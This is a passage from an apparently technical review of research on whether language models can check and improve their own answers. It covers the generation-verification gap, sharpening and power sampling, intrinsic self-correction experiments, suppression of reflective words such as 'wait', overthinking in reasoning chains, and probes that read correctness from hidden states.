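$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

Here $J$ is average accuracy, $f$ is the generator, $g$ is the verifier, and $f_g$ is the generator's set of answers after the verifier has filtered or reweighted them.

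In the version published in 2025, Song and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Three of the model's five answers give the correct $10, so its accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and one wrong one, so 66.7% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 6.7 percentage points. For the 80/20 checker, which raised accuracy from 20% to 50%, the gap is 30 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement. For the 80/20 checker, that is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

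One study tested models that had received only pretraining, drawing 128 answers to each question and having a model judge each answer once. When the model explained its judgement and gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap on math problems grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. The smallest models gained little or nothing. The gap in percentage points showed no such trend.

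Song and colleagues also had models of different sizes judge one another. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, when the judge gave each answer a written score. The models are from Alibaba's Qwen-2 family, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Generator | Judged by 0.5 | Judged by 1.5 | Judged by 7 | Judged by 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
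| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7 | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72 | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

With written scores, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as 3 points from judging its own answers. The relative gap rises with size partly because larger models make fewer errors, so the same two-point gain removes a larger share of them. Gains were much larger when a big model judged a small one's answers, which in effect adds the stronger model's knowledge. The weakest judge lowered the strongest model's accuracy.

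The same study provides evidence that different checks by one model are not fully redundant. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.3 points when it filtered its answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", and 2.8 points when it filtered them by a written score. It gained 7.7 points when it kept only the answers that passed both filters.

On two kinds of task, some or all models showed no gap. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, every Qwen-2 model gained less than one point, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues explain that a model that has never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model raised its accuracy from 9% to 26%, but the smaller ones gained nothing. Sudoku's rules are easy to state, but applying them reliably takes skill. Song and colleagues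 suggest that the smaller models had seen many worked checks of math problems in pretraining but few of sudoku, though they offered this explanation only after seeing the result.

### Stronger models gain less from a second look

More recent models do not continue the upward trend. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured the gain from judging as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the solver's original accuracy. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from a different model family. Newer reasoning models, such as Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers.

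To find out why, the researchers searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". Qwen3 used them in 96% of its solutions and DeepSeek in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The researchers suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving, so a separate check adds little. Searching for phrases can't show whether those checks improved the answers.

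Shared errors may also explain why a separate check adds little. The more a solver's answers resembled a verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. The two explanations are connected, because a model that checks as it goes will correct the mistakes it can recognise, and those left in its final answer will tend to be ones it can't. A separate check can therefore add little even when the chain already contains a useful evaluator.

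Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on factual or specialist knowledge, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as a solver.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Even so, models can sometimes recognise a fact that they can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. As training went on, the researchers tested whether a model could name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

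The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some points verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. Training on unrelated facts then damaged generation more than verification. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models generated the new answer but still accepted the old one, so an internal evaluator in that condition can't choose between the two.

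OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern when tested on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For obscure or old events, the models could neither recall nor recognise the answer. For events with more coverage, the models could recognise the answer but not recall it, and with even more coverage they could do both.

These results are consistent with the near-zero gap on Natural Questions because the two experiments measured different things. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether a model could judge answers that someone else supplied. To improve itself, a model has to reject its own wrong answers, which are likely to be the ones it finds most plausible, and it also has to generate the right answer. A model that would recognise "Hoibalbali" as correct but never writes it gains nothing from generating more answers and filtering them.

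### The theory of sharpening

Huang and colleagues developed their idea of sharpening into a theory of what a model can achieve as its own evaluator. They call self-improvement "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one" because, on their account, it extracts knowledge instead of creating it. Their evaluator is a self-reward, which is any score a model can compute for a response without outside help. The simplest such score is the log probability the model gives to the whole response. A perfectly sharpened model would always produce the highest-scoring response.

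The cost of reaching that response by sampling depends on how often the model already produces it. If $y^*(x)$ is the highest-scoring response to prompt $x$, and $\pi$ gives the original model's probabilities, their coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

If the best response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100, which is also the average number of tries needed to see that response once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their scores needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. The coefficient can grow exponentially with response length. A method that adjusts the number of samples to each prompt can improve on the bound's dependence on the desired accuracy, but it still needs coverage.

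Deliberate exploration can remove the need for coverage when the scores follow a pattern. Suppose each response has 20 yes-or-no features, and its score is the sum of a separate contribution from each. Blind sampling might need a million tries to find the best of the roughly one million combinations. But scoring one response and then 20 variants, each with a single feature changed, gives enough information to work out the best combination after only 21 scores. Huang and colleagues prove a related result for models whose probabilities depend on known features in a similarly simple way, provided that the best response is clearly ahead of the runner-up. The number of samples needed then depends on the number of features, not on how rare the best response is. Their method tries responses that the original model would seldom write, but the self-reward that guides it still comes entirely from that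 model. The search for a proof may not have such a simple structure.

### Experiments with probability as the evaluator

In 2024 experiments, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each prompt and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, for at least one model on every task. Performance usually stopped improving after 10 or 20 responses, and in some cases it got worse. Sometimes the model was too weak for its probabilities to be useful in choosing a response. In other cases the method favoured short responses, because every extra token lowers a response's probability, and so lost the benefit of working through the problem.

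They also found that most models nearly always produced at least one correct answer among the 50 responses. This means very little on tasks with four options, because 50 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The finding is more informative for math problems with numerical answers.

More recent work uses a gentler form of sharpening, which raises the probability of every complete response to a power and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, taking the fourth power gives 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%. This is a large improvement if the 60% answer is correct, but if the 30% answer is correct, the chance of giving it falls to 6%.

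Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, report that this approach matched or exceeded one-shot results from GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning with outside rewards. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found a simpler explanation for such gains. They showed that existing samplers do not reach the intended distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and behave more like a search for probable text. Their table compares accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

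| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, pretraining only | Qwen2.5-7B, trained to follow instructions | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best of N by average token probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |

Low-temperature sampling favours probable tokens one at a time, without looking ahead. For the model with only pretraining, it achieved about three quarters of power sampling's total gain. Best-of-N selection came close to power sampling on the two Qwen models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, every method changed accuracy by less than four points, with one exception.

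The exception came from Talwar and colleagues' own method, which trains a model to match the sharpened distribution more closely. It raised the instruction-trained Qwen model from 36% to 41% on GPQA, but it made the model with only pretraining collapse into overly short answers. With mild sharpening, the instruction-trained model also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in many tries, which suggests that the method brought out reasoning the model had rarely sampled. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) also trained models this way, without reference answers, and raised MATH500 scores by up to 23 points.

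### What "hidden knowledge" concedes

Huang and colleagues accept part of the case against closed chains when they describe self-improvement as extraction. Sharpening can't reveal which misconception a student holds or what a missing medical test would have found. Sampling and selection alone also can't produce an answer that the model would almost never write.

Saying that a proof was already "in the model" concedes little in mathematics. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every possible text, so in a loose sense it already contains almost every proof, along with far more false ones. A library of all possible pages would contain the same proofs, but a mathematician couldn't use it without a way to find them. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. It would write the whole proof about once in 10⁶⁰ tries, far too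 rarely for best-of-N selection to find it. If an evaluator reliably judged every step, the model would need only about 400 attempts at single steps, so the judgements make it practical to find the proof.

Sharpening uses the self-reward as an evaluator, so it does not show that a chain can search well without one. Huang and colleagues assume that the responses a model rates highest tend to be good, and support this with experiments. Their theorems guarantee only that a method will reach the highest-rated response, which may be false.

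## Experiments in which models check their own answers

A model that revises its only answer can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In best-of-N selection, by contrast, a poor evaluator may choose badly, but it doesn't change the candidates. Researchers call revision without outside feedback intrinsic self-correction. They usually test it by showing a model its own answer and asking it to look again.

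### The break-even rule

Let $A$ be the share of first answers that are right, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta=(1-A)\,R-A\,H.$$

Revision raises accuracy only if the model fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, fixes 30% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. It gains 3 percentage points and loses 4.5, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points. At 60% initial accuracy, the same rates would raise accuracy by 9 points.

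The break-even accuracy is $R/(R+H)$, or 86% in this example. For checking to improve accuracy, a model that is right 90% of the time must fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. At 99%, it must fix them at more than 99 times that rate.

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) cites work by Liu and Meng that describes repeated revision with a two-state model like Miranda's. If both rates stayed the same in every round, accuracy would settle at the break-even level, wherever it started. Real rates probably change, because models fix the easiest errors first.

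*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the damage rate into the chance that the check flags a right answer as wrong and the chance that the retry then replaces it with a wrong one. The repair rate depends on both noticing an error and fixing it, as it does inside a reasoning chain, so better detection does little for a model that never learned the right answer.

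### The 2023 finding

The best-known negative result comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had each model answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems and CommonSenseQA's multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one revision | After two |
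|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | Math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2 | Math | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier papers had reported gains on the same benchmarks, but their procedure used the answer key to stop revising as soon as an answer was right, which sets the damage rate to zero. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the everyday questions. Blind guessing would explain most of that gain. Each question has five options, so trying two of the other four after a wrong answer would find the right one half the time and raise the score to about 88%.

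Another reported success came from a constrained writing task in which the revision prompt described the requirements more fully than the first prompt had. Revision raised the score from 53% to 61%. When Huang, Chen and colleagues gave the full requirements at the start, the first draft scored 82% and revision lowered the score to 75%.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (2023) concluded that the models it tested could not properly judge whether their reasoning was right. That was a fair conclusion about models from 2023, which lacked the long reasoning training that later became standard.

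### Revision on tasks with easy checks

In June 2026, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, reported much better results. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro, using two versions of Gemini Pro for different tasks. The six benchmarks were:

- SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula
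- BBEH, a varied collection of hard reasoning tasks
- Multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge
- The word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames

For SAT and the word games, the model answered and then revised. For BBEH and HLE, it also wrote a critique in between.

The two tasks in the next table differ most in how easily a model can check an answer. A model can check a SAT answer just by substituting the values into each clause of the formula, but there is usually no such test for an HLE answer. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the shares of all questions that Stav and colleagues report.

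| Model | SAT accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | HLE accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% | 0% | 11% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% | 0.5% | 13.5% → 20% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% | 0.7% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
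| Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34% → 35% | 16% | 27% |

Accuracy rose for every model on both tasks, though only the HLE gains of DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant. The reasons for the gains appear to differ between the tasks. On SAT, the models kept nearly all their right answers and fixed at least half of the wrong ones, which requires telling the two apart. On HLE, Claude Haiku changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones. If its revised answers had been unrelated to its first ones, it would have fixed 13.5% of its errors and spoiled 86.5% of its right answers, which is close to what happened. Its score still rose because so few of its first answers were right.

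Results on BBEH fell between the two. All five models improved on its open-ended questions, by 1.4 to 11.7 points, but two did slightly worse on its multiple-choice questions. Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate each kind of BBEH task for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it takes. The average gain from revision correlated with both ratings, at 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning. Revision did little or nothing for tasks such as recommending a film, which rated low on both.

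In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider its clue, Claude Haiku replaced it in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Because it replaced nearly every clue, it wasn't using the second pass to judge the original clues.

Stav and colleagues compared a single answer with a procedure that used two or three calls to the model. They did not test whether using the same number of calls to generate independent answers and take a vote would help more. In a 2023 test on GSM8K, a vote among nine answers scored 88%, while a debate in which models criticised one another scored 83% with nine responses. The low damage on SAT is still good evidence of an internal evaluator, even if voting would raise the score more for the same number of calls.

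### Many models, three tasks

A September 2026 study by Zhang covered more models on fewer tasks, with 29 open models and 82 combinations of model and task. Besides GSM8K, it used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause, a set of questions about whether statements about correlations support a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 combinations on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

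| Model | Task | First accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89% | 35% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 86% | 21% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 80% | 48% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17% | 35% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 67% | 40% | 3.3% | +11.2 |

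The first two rows illustrate the break-even rule. The larger Llama model corrected over a third of its errors but still became less accurate overall. Olmo became more accurate despite correcting only a fifth of its errors, because it changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones.

The largest gain on GSM8K calls for some caution. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17%, on problems that GPT-3.5 had solved 76% of the time three years earlier. Its first prompt probably left it little room to work the problems out, in which case the "revision" was partly its first proper attempt.

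The wording of the instruction also mattered. On BoolQ, Zhang had 11 models review the same first answers under five different instructions, all of which lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least. The more strongly a prompt encouraged the models to switch, the more the answers changed from right to wrong outnumbered those changed from wrong to right.

A score can also stay the same when the model hasn't checked its answers. Olmo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The procedure kept the old answer unless the model clearly asked for a change, and it did so by default in 432 cases where the model gave no explicit verdict.

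Zhang also trained a separate program, called a gate, to predict from the first response whether revision was worth trying. On BoolQ, always revising lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81% to 72%, while using the gate raised it to 86%. But on Corr2Cause, a gate prevented a 28-point gain for another model. The gates were trained on questions with known answers, so they brought in outside judgement. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every gate was tested only on new questions. The study also leaves out commercial frontier models.

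### What a second look has to work with

A corrector introduces more errors when it doesn't have the evidence behind the answer. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested this on machine transcripts of speech. A model given only the text introduced errors into 13% to 32% of correct transcripts, depending on the collection. When it also had the recording, it introduced errors into only 1% to 3%. In one case the text-only corrector changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". Both phrases make sense, so only the recording can show which one the speaker used.

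Access to the whole problem doesn't guarantee an easy repair either. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failed attempts by a model that solved about 28% of its problems. Only a third of the failures contained an equation that a program could identify as false, and in about half of those, the false equation was the first step. So at most 16% of the failures had a correct beginning to build on. Repairing the rest meant solving the whole problem again, and these were the questions the model found hardest. Telling the model what kind of mistake it had made raised its success rate on a retry from 15.1% to 18.5%.

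### Ten rounds of "improve this"

Repeating the request many times is a more direct test of a closed chain. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran 144 sequences in which a model was asked ten times to improve its previous output. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were small and inexpensive for their time. The tasks covered arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection. Half of the sequences received no outside help, while the other half received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual lookup, and then continued unaided.

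DeVilling's main measure was edit distance, the share of the text that changes from one round to the next. Without the outside check, it fell 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop was 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. With the outside check, edit distance rose 28%, from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after it. DeVilling concludes, much as Shin does about debates, that reflection without outside contact settles into rewording.

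Edit distance alone can't support that conclusion. A model that finds the right answer and then leaves it alone would produce the same falling curve. So would a procedure that repeatedly improves an estimate of the square root of 2, because the estimate changes less as it gets closer to the answer. A simple explanation for the rebound is that new information gives the model something to write about. DeVilling also told the models to improve their text without adding new information, which discourages large changes.

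Correctness, the more relevant measure, stayed flat or fell slightly over the unaided rounds in arithmetic and programming. This finding rests on about 36 sequences, and DeVilling reports no matching rise in correctness after the outside check. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that small models of that period gained nothing from being asked repeatedly, but it doesn't establish that one outside check would have improved their answers. DeVilling's LessWrong post, *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, claims less than its title suggests. In it, DeVilling says that the experiment doesn't show that all reflection is useless and that larger models remain untested.

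### Reflection inside a single chain

In all these experiments, a person or program decides when the model should check, and the request may suggest that something is wrong. The model's earlier answer also remains in its context, and Sinha and colleagues found that a history of mistakes can make further ones more likely. A reasoning model trained on problems with known answers may have learned when to check and what to look for. Poor results from a prompted second pass are therefore weak evidence about checks that the model starts itself.

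In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for self-checks in the chains of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 chains from each model on five sets of math problems and used another language model to mark each point where a chain reached a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

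Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The gains are small but positive, so by the break-even rule these models corrected more wrong answers than they introduced. If the first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points removes more than a sixth of the remaining errors. The study's definition leaves out most of the places where an evaluator could help. A model may reject three approaches and correct a sign error before it reaches any answer, and Kang and colleagues count all of that as part of the first try.

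A training experiment in the same paper suggests that the reasoning before the first candidate answer matters more than the reasoning after it. The researchers trained two models on chains that stopped at the first candidate answer, and others on chains that continued to the sixth. The longer chains raised final accuracy by about 4 points on average. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and later corrections contributed only 0.3 points.

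### Taking away the word "wait"

Reasoning models often begin a check with a word such as "wait" or "hmm". In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) lowered the probability of these words at every step, making them almost impossible for models to produce. They also suppressed "but", "however", "check" and "verify". They tested three models with 32 billion parameters or fewer on the AMC and the harder AIME, two American high-school mathematics competitions. The table compares accuracy with the words allowed, with them suppressed, and with prompts that tell the model to skip its reasoning.

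| Model | Test | Ordinary chain | Words suppressed | Told to skip reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91% | 96% | 73% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 67% | 68% | 40% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59% | 63% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 67% | 64% | 20% |

Suppressing the words shortened the chains by 13% to 31% and barely changed accuracy. Skipping most of the reasoning lowered accuracy far more. Models can still check their answers without these words, so the results don't show that checking is unnecessary. In one example, Qwen3-32B discarded a false solution and tested its result in both original equations without using any of the suppressed words. Without the suppression, it had derived much the same algebra five times.

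The ban did more harm to smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating the chains of stronger models. Their accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by over 12 points. The ban removed something useful from these models, but mostly repetition from others. Wang and colleagues think that the smaller models rely on the banned words to organise their reasoning.

*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) banned a longer list of about thirty reflective words in two small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Again, the models continued to check and revise without them. On AIME 2024, the larger model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 tries rose from 48% to 59%, but the smaller model's accuracy on a single try fell from 15% to 10%. Every chain had to end within 4,096 tokens, which may have favoured any change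 that made chains shorter. Banning random words generally gave worse results than banning the reflective ones, so the effect did not come only from disturbing the text.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, distinguished two uses of "wait". They cut reasoning chains off at successive points and measured the probability the model then gave to the right answer. This probability often jumped at one point instead of rising gradually. A "wait" before the jump, which they called rethinking, usually came with a new line of thought. After the jump, "wait" usually introduced a re-check of an answer the model had already reached.

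One experiment compared R1-32B, which had learned from about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which had learned from about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many "waits" to signal rethinking, but each was only about a quarter as likely to come before a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the right answer's probability. A thousand examples seem to be enough to teach a model to write "wait", but not enough to teach it when reconsidering will help.

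Hwang's team also suppressed the words that were more common in wrong chains, including "wait" and "alternatively". Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B, but rose by one point for s1.1-32B. The loss for QwQ-32B contrasts with the small changes Wang's team found, though the two teams suppressed different words and used mostly different tests.

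Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis of "wait" as correlational. The labels depend only on position, so a pointless "wait" shortly before the leap also counts as rethinking. The leap may come from a calculation that was already under way. None of the suppression studies can detect a judgement that leaves no trace in the text, because that would require measuring the network's internal activity.

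### Whether more thinking time helps

Researchers can lengthen a reasoning chain with budget forcing, which replaces the marker that ends the model's reasoning with the word "Wait" (*Thinking Long, but Short*, 2026). In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), Zhou, Ling and colleagues used this method to vary the thinking time of R1-32B and s1-32B on 60 AIME problems. R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28% at 500 tokens to 46.5% at 4,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell slightly to 54.9% at 16,000.

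The rise in accuracy is large, but the later fall is about half a problem out of 60. Zhou's team also counted answers that changed between right and wrong, and those counts imply a net loss of 55 right answers between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. That can't be true if accuracy fell by less than a point, so the counts shouldn't be relied on. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence of diminishing returns than of harm.

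The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar curve, in which accuracy typically rises with chain length, peaks and then declines. Differences in problem difficulty may explain part of this pattern. When a model sets the length of its own chain, it tends to write more on problems that are hard for it, and it would get more of those wrong at any length.

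Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, avoided this difficulty by following individual chains. They forced the model to answer after every step and recorded whether each answer was right. They then compared the model's normal final answer with its answer at an "optimal" stopping point, the first step where the forced answer was right.

| Model | Test | No reasoning | Normal chain | Stopped at first right answer |
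|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37% | 56% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25% | 58% | 92% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37% | 64% | 85% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11% | 39% | 72% |

Normal reasoning was much better than none. But in a third of the AIME chains, the model would have answered correctly if stopped at some earlier point, yet its final answer was wrong. Caldarella's team calls this harmful overthinking.

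The last column is an upper limit that no model can reach alone, because finding the stopping point requires the answer key. It resembles best-of-N selection with a perfect checker. Qwen3's AIME chains averaged 372 steps, so each had hundreds of chances to pass through the right answer, including by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but on tests with images they found more harmful overthinking on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). This weakens the objection about luck but doesn't remove it, because a model can also pass through several plausible answers on an open-ended question.

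Forced answers can also mislead by being wrong when the chain has already written the right answer. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) examined, for each of two models, 100 points at which the forced answer was wrong. The chain had already written the right answer in 6 cases for Qwen3 and 24 for a DeepSeek model. The audit also tested chains every 256 tokens and followed wrong answers that later became right. About 82% to 83% of these corrected answers were still right at each of the next four tests, so most were not passing guesses.

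Caldarella's team tried to stop chains early without using the answer key, by ending a chain once its forced answer had stayed the same for several steps. Waiting for five unchanged steps cut the average chain from 17.2 steps to 8.9 but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, and waiting for only two lowered it to 63.2%. Some stable answers were wrong, and the rule cut off some steps in which the model would have corrected itself.

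## Evidence of a learned evaluator inside the model

To find judgements that a model doesn't write down, researchers look at the numbers the network computes as it produces each token. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the list has 2,048 entries.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states. To build one for correctness, researchers collect many hidden states, label each according to whether the model's answer was right, and adjust the classifier until its predictions fit the labels, leaving the model unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results.

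Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

The labels come from an answer key, so a successful probe shows that someone with the key can learn to read correctness from the hidden states, but the model itself may never do so. Suppose the hidden states record how long a question is, and the model tends to fail on long questions. A probe could then predict errors from length alone, even if nothing in the network uses length to decide whether to check its work. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the general point that a readable signal may have no causal connection to what the model writes. To test for a connection, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model behaves differently.

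### Reading correctness from a chain

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed six open reasoning models, five of them distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They split each chain wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted each piece's answer and compared it with the true answer. The probe read the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece.

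On new problems of the same kind, nearly all the probes had an AUROC above 0.7, and one exceeded 0.9 on AIME competition problems. Their predicted probabilities were usually within 10 percentage points of the observed frequencies, though the average gap reached 14 points on AIME. Many of the best probes were linear, so the signal was not hard to extract.

The next table shows how well probes for one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, transferred to other kinds of problem. MATH is a set of competition problems, and KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

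| Probe trained on | AUROC on GSM8K | On MATH | On AIME | On KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between the two easier sets of math problems but poorly from math to logic. On AIME, their ranking of answers worsened less than their probability estimates, which were off by 25 to 31 points. Part of the reason may be that 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, compared with 35% on AIME. A probe trained mostly on right answers will tend to be overconfident on harder problems.

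A probe could also predict correctness before the model had finished working out an answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 79% at the end of a piece of reasoning, about 69% halfway through and about 65% after the first tenth. Always guessing that the answer was right would score about 77%, so only the final accuracy beats that baseline, and only slightly. The early signal may also reflect the difficulty of the problem more than the quality of the work, since a model can often recognise an easy problem before starting on it.

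To test whether the models make full use of the signal, Zhang and colleagues stopped each chain once the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer reached a set threshold. With a threshold of 85%, R1-Distill-Llama-8B used 24% fewer tokens on MATH and was 88.2% accurate, compared with 88.6% for full chains. A threshold of 90% reduced tokens by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was about 5 percentage points less accurate for a similar reduction in tokens. They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. The result shows that the probe was better than the model at determining when to stop, but the probe was trained on about a thousand problems with known answers.

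The models had also learned from outside labels indirectly, by imitating the chains of R1, whose training rewarded right answers. A probe on an ordinary version of Llama, which had not been trained to imitate those chains, performed much worse. This suggests that learning to write long chains strengthens the signal. But the comparison covered only one pair of models, and the probe could pick up the results of checks written out in the reasoning model's chains.

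Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) raise further objections in *ChainSearch*. The study never changed the signal to test its effect, it discarded unfinished chains, and the models may have seen the MATH problems in training. When they repeated the setup with a related model on AIME 2025, 57% of chains ran past the 10,000-token limit. Discarding unfinished chains matters less for MATH, where the probing data kept 491 of 500 test problems under a higher limit. The lack of a causal test is a more serious gap.

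### A verifier that reads hidden states

In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) used the same kind of signal for best-of-N selection. Their hidden-state reward model is a small network with about 2 million parameters that reads the generator's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and scores the whole solution. To train it, they had the generator write 64 solutions to each problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, without labelling individual steps.

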